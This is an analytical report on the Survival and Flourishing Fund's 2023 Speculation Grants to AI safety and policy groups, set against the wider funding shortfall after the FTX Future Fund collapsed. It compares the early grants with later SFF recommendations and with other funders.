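Kayla Blomquist co-founded the Oxford China Policy Lab with other researchers at Oxford to study the risks from competition between the United States and China, especially in AI. Its exact starting date is less clear than those of Apollo and Orthogonal. SFF's tables list the lab's grants under the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that handles money and administration for small research groups. The lab's Speculation Grant was the smallest of the year, and money from the Future of Life Institute mattered far more to its budget. By 2025 SFF was recommending $719,000 for the lab.

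The AI Governance and Strategy team at Rethink Priorities became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works mainly on American AI policy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists the institute under its new name in 2024, with Rethink Priorities still receiving the money on its behalf. The $175,000 Speculation Grant did not pay to start a new group, since IAPS was an existing team with a new name and ambition. Rethink Priorities has since had another AI strategy team, for which SFF recommended $28,000 in 2025.

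A $20,000 Speculation Grant was for the organisers of the SLT Summit, named after singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that relates how a model learns to the geometry of its possible parameter settings. Jesse Hoogland and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped organise the summit in June 2023. That October, with Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden, they announced Timaeus, which uses the theory to study how abilities and values develop during training. Timaeus is listed separately in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 table, with $426,000 from SFF and $29,400 from Lightspeed, and is not marked as having received a Speculation Grant.

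Palisade Research, another young group, also has no such mark. Jeffrey Ladish founded it to study and demonstrate dangerous abilities in AI systems. In 2023, SFF recommended $164,000 for it and Lightspeed recommended $401,627. Both groups can be mistaken for products of the Speculation Grants programme because Tallinn supported them in the same year.

### What SFF recommended for them later

The table shows later recommendations for these groups, with Timaeus and Palisade included for comparison. The 2025 figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). That year SFF introduced matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give, so the last column shows how much of each 2025 total was conditional.

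| Group | Speculation Grant in 2023 | Recommended in 2024 | Recommended in 2025 | Conditional part of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $600,000 | $1,621,000 | $772,000 | none |
| Apollo Research | $490,000 | $251,000 | not listed | |
| Orthogonal | $275,000 | not listed | not listed | |
| Rethink Priorities' team, later IAPS | $175,000 | $183,000 | $572,000 | $300,000 |
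| SLT Summit organisers, later Timaeus | $20,000, for the summit | $343,000 | $276,000 | $206,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $13,645 | $219,000 | $719,000 | $239,000 |
| Palisade Research | none marked | $586,000 | $1,133,000 | $928,000 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce its main 2026 recommendations in September, but no full list appears to have come out by early December.

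The size of a group's Speculation Grant was a poor guide to how much SFF later recommended for it. SFF recommended $938,000 over the next two years for the Oxford China Policy Lab, which had received the smallest grant of the six, and $251,000 for Apollo, which had received the second largest. Yet Apollo has the strongest public record of the six. It had other donors and paying customers by 2025, and later investors, so it may have needed SFF less or not applied. Its plans to become a company would not have ruled it out, because SFF also considers companies.

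Later support for a group therefore depends on its merit and need, the year's budget, and who the Recommenders are. SFF recommended $34.33 million in 2025, up from $19.01 million in 2024, which makes the fall in the Action Fund's total more striking and the rise in some of the others less so.

### Did the early money make a difference?

Apollo offers the best evidence, because it discussed its finances while it was still raising its first year's money. It told the Manifund regrantors that it could pay its existing team for about a year. If it spent evenly, the money would have lasted about nine months without the Speculation Grant. Apollo said that having more than ten months' money made planning much easier and helped it hire experienced people, who were often unwilling to join an organisation that might soon run out. By its own estimate of $150,000 to $250,000 a year for each researcher,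 $490,000 would pay for two or three researchers for a year.

The grant's timing probably mattered too, because Apollo wanted new staff to start between September and November 2023, and how many offers it made for its testing team depended partly on funding. A group that waited for the round's regular grants, due by the end of September, would have had to recruit later or before it knew what it could afford. SFF ultimately recommended more than $490,000 for Apollo in that round, so the Speculation Grant gave Apollo money sooner but didn't increase the total.

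However, other donors might have given some of this money if SFF hadn't. Austin Chen of Manifund suggested that regrantors might not fund Apollo's full request because Lightspeed and SFF would probably support it. Apollo complained that several donors had given less, or nothing, because they expected others to fill the gap. An early SFF grant can discourage other donors in this way, but it can also reassure them that a new group is worth funding. The Manifund discussion doesn't show which effect was larger. Open Philanthropy had given three times as much, so Apollo would almost certainly have existed without the Speculators.

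Neither Timaeus nor Palisade has a Speculation Grant marked in 2023, but both were still receiving SFF recommendations two years later. Palisade is a weaker example because $195,500 of its Lightspeed money came in the first tranche and could have included a fast venture grant, while Timaeus received its Lightspeed money only in the second tranche. These cases don't show that waiting is harmless, because a group that ran out of money while it waited would be much less likely to appear in later tables.

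The early grants had their clearest effect on total funding at Orthogonal and the Action Fund, where they exceeded the later recommendations by $220,000 and $180,000 respectively. For Orthogonal, which had no large parent organisation, the extra money could have paid for another year or more of a researcher's work, but there is less information about its later work than about any other group's. For the Action Fund, the extra money probably made campaigning easier, but its parent organisation, which was recommended $893,000 in the same round, might have found another way to pay for it.

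The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says it generally does not track what grantees do after a grant, so it has no systematic record of what became of them. It leaves any reporting requirements to the organisations that send the money. Later Recommenders see new applications, which presumably describe past work, but they are deciding what to fund next. Outsiders would learn more from asking each 2023 recipient what it would have done without the early money than from the later recommendations, even though grantees have reason to be polite about their donors.

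## How did the grants fit the funding of 2023, after FTX's collapse?

The FTX Future Fund made grants from the fortune that Sam Bankman-Fried appeared to have made from FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange. It opened in February 2022 and planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million (Kahn, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, 2022).

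AI safety received a minority of this. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts the Future Fund's AI safety grants from February to August 2022 at about $32 million, though the figure is too high if many of them were never paid. They included $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell, and $250,000 for a survey by AI Impacts, which later received a Speculation Grant. SFF's two rounds of 2022 came to about $18 million for all causes, far less than the Future Fund had promised AI safety alone in half a year. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI), at least 20 researchers at leading universities had Future Fund grants of more than $100,000 each.

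FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned the same day and said the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

### The risk of having to give money back

Grantees who had already been paid might have to return the money. In an American bankruptcy, the people winding up a company can sometimes recover payments it made shortly before it failed, usually within 90 days. The *EA and LW Forums Weekly Summary (7th Nov – 13th Nov)* (2022) warned that FTX's creditors might reclaim money received after 11 August and, though this was much less likely, some earlier grants. A charity with enough in the bank for several months' salaries could therefore be afraid to spend it.

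Some grantees also felt that they should return the money even if the law did not require it, because it might have belonged to FTX's customers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, disagreed in one of that month's most popular posts on the EA Forum (2022), the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. He urged people not to hurt themselves by returning payment for work they had already done.

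One reader suggested that another donor could promise to cover any money that grantees had to return. Open Philanthropy, the foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, said it did not expect to do this. Another reader noted that such a promise could encourage lawsuits, since creditors who would not sue a penniless student might well sue one with a rich backer.

Several small emergency funds opened within days of FTX's collapse. Nonlinear, a non-profit, offered help to grantees who could get by on less than $10,000, and a separate microgrants scheme had $6,000 in total. SFF's Speculators had far more money, about $10 million between them by December.

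### How other funders responded

In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its "longtermist" work, which covered AI risk, biosecurity and building the effective altruism community. On 16 November, it invited applications from groups that had lost Future Fund money, or that wanted to set aside what they had received so they could return it. It warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them.

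Open Philanthropy's pause on most new longtermist funding commitments ended around the new year. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) explained how it set its new standard. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, and worked out how far down the list they could afford to fund. By value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own past grants would still have qualified outright, and another 30% would have qualified under certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate. Karnofsky's best single estimate of the share that would have qualified was 55%.

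FTX's collapse explains only part of Open Philanthropy's higher bar for grants. Open Philanthropy had more applicants to choose from, partly because of FTX and partly because the field was growing, and a fall in the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had reduced its capital. It still expected its longtermist spending to stay level or grow, and it could roughly double that spending before it would be on course to use up its capital within 20 years.

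The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants and supports many individuals, was under more financial pressure. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the fund had raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available to the field. Under the new bar, it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022. Karnofsky's figures are shares of dollars rather than of grants, so comparing them with this one does not show which funder tightened more.

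Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund rose from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. FTX's collapse probably contributed to the latest rise, but demand was already growing quickly while FTX's Future Fund was open. By 3 July 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund had $993,000 in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the grants that cleared its new bar. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers and a designer of SFF's programme, wrote that an enormous number of good projects could no longer pay people what they had before.

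### Did SFF give more because of FTX?

SFF doubled the Speculators' budgets to meet a greater need for funding. *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets* gave Tallinn's reason as "the recent extraordinary need", and SFF's own forum post that December mentioned "numerous emails recently" from organisations that wanted money quickly.

The regular rounds also grew, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's totals show:

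| Round | SFF's estimate beforehand | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First round of 2022 | $5 million to $10 million | $8.06 million |
| Second round of 2022 | $8 million | $10 million |
| First round of 2023 | $10 million | $21 million |
| Second round of 2023 | $9 million to $21 million | $21.29 million, including $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants |

The year's total rose from $18.1 million to $42.3 million, or to $32.7 million without Lightspeed. SFF gave no reason for the increase in its announcements, and FTX's collapse may not fully explain it. People were still asking SFF when its next round would be in early December 2022, a month after the collapse. SFF therefore appears to have already known about FTX when it published its $10 million estimate for that round, and it then gave twice as much.

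SFF gave more than it estimated in six of its ten main rounds from 2019 to 2024, and never gave less. In five of those six rounds, the excess was less than a third. Funders can raise the amount if they like the applications or the Recommenders' analysis, and both Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute were contributing. The larger increase could have come from stronger applications, or from applications by good groups that FTX had left short of money, which would make FTX an indirect cause.

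The main round grew, so groups that waited for it did not have less money available to them. One commenter on the announcement of the doubled budgets had understood that the main round would not grow and that Tallinn was only giving money earlier.

### How the Speculation Grants compared with other money

The table compares the $5.87 million with funding from other sources. The figures for Open Philanthropy, Manifund, the Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund come from the funding overview. The first three cover AI safety only, while the Long-Term Future Fund's figure is its total.

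| Source | Amount | Speed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculation Grants, 2023 rounds | $5.87 million | a week at best, then about a month for payment | any one of about 20 Speculators |
| Rest of SFF's 2023 totals, including Lightspeed | about $36 million | three to four months from deadline to payment in SFF's own rounds | Recommenders and Funders, or Lightspeed's evaluators |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2023 | $6.67 million | median reply in 29 days, up to April | a few fund managers |
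| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | about $46 million | | its own staff |
| Manifund, 2024 | $1.5 million | | mainly individual regrantors |
| FTX Future Fund, February to August 2022 | about $32 million | | staff and regrantors |

The first two rows add up to SFF's $42.3 million for the year. Adding the Speculation Grants to that total would count them twice, because it already includes them, except perhaps for the $199,000 by which GovAI's grant exceeded its recommendation. The first round's total is rounded too coarsely to show whether SFF included that $199,000.

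About $5.1 million of the Speculation Grants went to work on AI. This was roughly a sixth of what the Future Fund had promised the field in half a year, too little to replace that funding, but nearly as much as the Long-Term Future Fund granted in all of 2023. The Speculation Grants also went to different recipients than the Long-Term Future Fund's, whose average grant between January 2022 and April 2023 was about $37,000, while the median Speculation Grant was $175,000. When FTX failed, SFF could fund only charities and projects hosted by charities, so an independent researcher who had lost a Future Fund stipend usually had to seek funding elsewhere.

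The closest precedent was the Future Fund's own regranting programme, which also gave budgets to outsiders, hoping they would find projects its staff would miss. Under its announced rules, staff reviewed each grant before paying it, the fund paid regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants, and regrantors' budgets expired after six months. Regrantors therefore had a reason to spend their budgets before the deadline, whereas Speculators could wait for something better.

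Many Speculators apparently did wait. The first-round grants came to $2.17 million, about a fifth of the $10 million available in December 2022, and the whole year's grants to less than $6 million. SFF may have recorded a few emergency grants under other rounds, and Lightspeed's totals probably include some venture grants. Still, the Speculators seem to have had more money than they wanted to spend on the applicants they saw.

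Manifund's regrantors could commit money just as independently, but they did so in public, so applicants could respond to a hesitant regrantor's doubts. Deciding privately probably made it easier for Speculators to turn down colleagues, but it makes it harder for outsiders to learn from their choices.

### Did the grants fill a gap, or only arrive early?

About two-thirds of the money would probably have come anyway, eleven weeks later in the first round and a month later in the second. At 5% interest, having that $3.94 million early was worth roughly $30,000. Paying early was therefore worth the trouble only if the groups would have lost something else by waiting, such as a hire or a lease.

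The timing of the grants probably mattered for some recipients. The Long-Term Future Fund was holding back grants in July 2023, when SFF expected Speculators to make most of their second-round decisions. MATS had received $316,000 from that fund in June 2022, and a year later it needed more than the fund could easily spare. Apollo was trying to hire for the autumn. Rethink Priorities had said in November 2022 that it needed new donors now that the Future Fund was gone, and its AI governance team later received $175,000 from Speculators.

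The evidence is weaker for the rest. SFF does not say which recipients had lost FTX money, and Apollo and Orthogonal started after the collapse, so they had no FTX grants to lose. Several others, including FAR AI and GovAI, were established groups that might have managed for another two or three months. Spending was low in the first round, when FTX's grantees should have been most desperate, which suggests that the Speculators saw fewer emergencies than Tallinn had prepared for. Spending may also have been low because the worst-hit people were individuals whom SFF could not fund.

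The programme is better described as providing mostly early money than as filling a gap, which a minority of the grants did. The $1.93 million that wasn't early money was extra funding, but more than half of it went to MATS and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which both had other support.

### Dependence on one donor

Any of about 20 Speculators could approve a grant to a group, but all the money came from Tallinn. The Future Fund's regranting had the same weakness, as many people chose grants but all their budgets disappeared when FTX failed. A group could not spread its risk by applying to Lightspeed or to SFF's regular round, because Tallinn was the main donor to both. Orthogonal had backing from two programmes with different decision-makers, but nearly all the money was probably Tallinn's.

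However, few groups could avoid depending on one donor or another. Open Philanthropy was the other large donor, and it had supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. A group that turned down Tallinn's money would often have relied on Moskovitz's instead. The Speculation Grants were a small part of Tallinn's giving that year, so they added little to the dependence that the regular rounds had already created.

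Prompt payment gives grantees some protection if a funder loses its money. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, had received only the first instalment of a $5 million grant from a Bankman-Fried family foundation when FTX collapsed, and the payments due in 2023 and 2024 went on hold. A Speculation Grant normally arrives within a month or two of approval, so if Tallinn had lost his fortune in 2023, a recipient would usually have kept its current budget but been unsure how to fund the next one.

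SFF has since taken steps that could attract other donors, such as matching pledges, under which Tallinn may give two dollars for every dollar a group raises elsewhere. SFF reports that its main 2026 round came to $63.64 million, and it lists Moskovitz alongside Tallinn as a Funder of some grants. Moskovitz's share can be very small. For the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, one of the 2023 recipients, SFF lists $3,000 from him and at least $429,000 from Tallinn.
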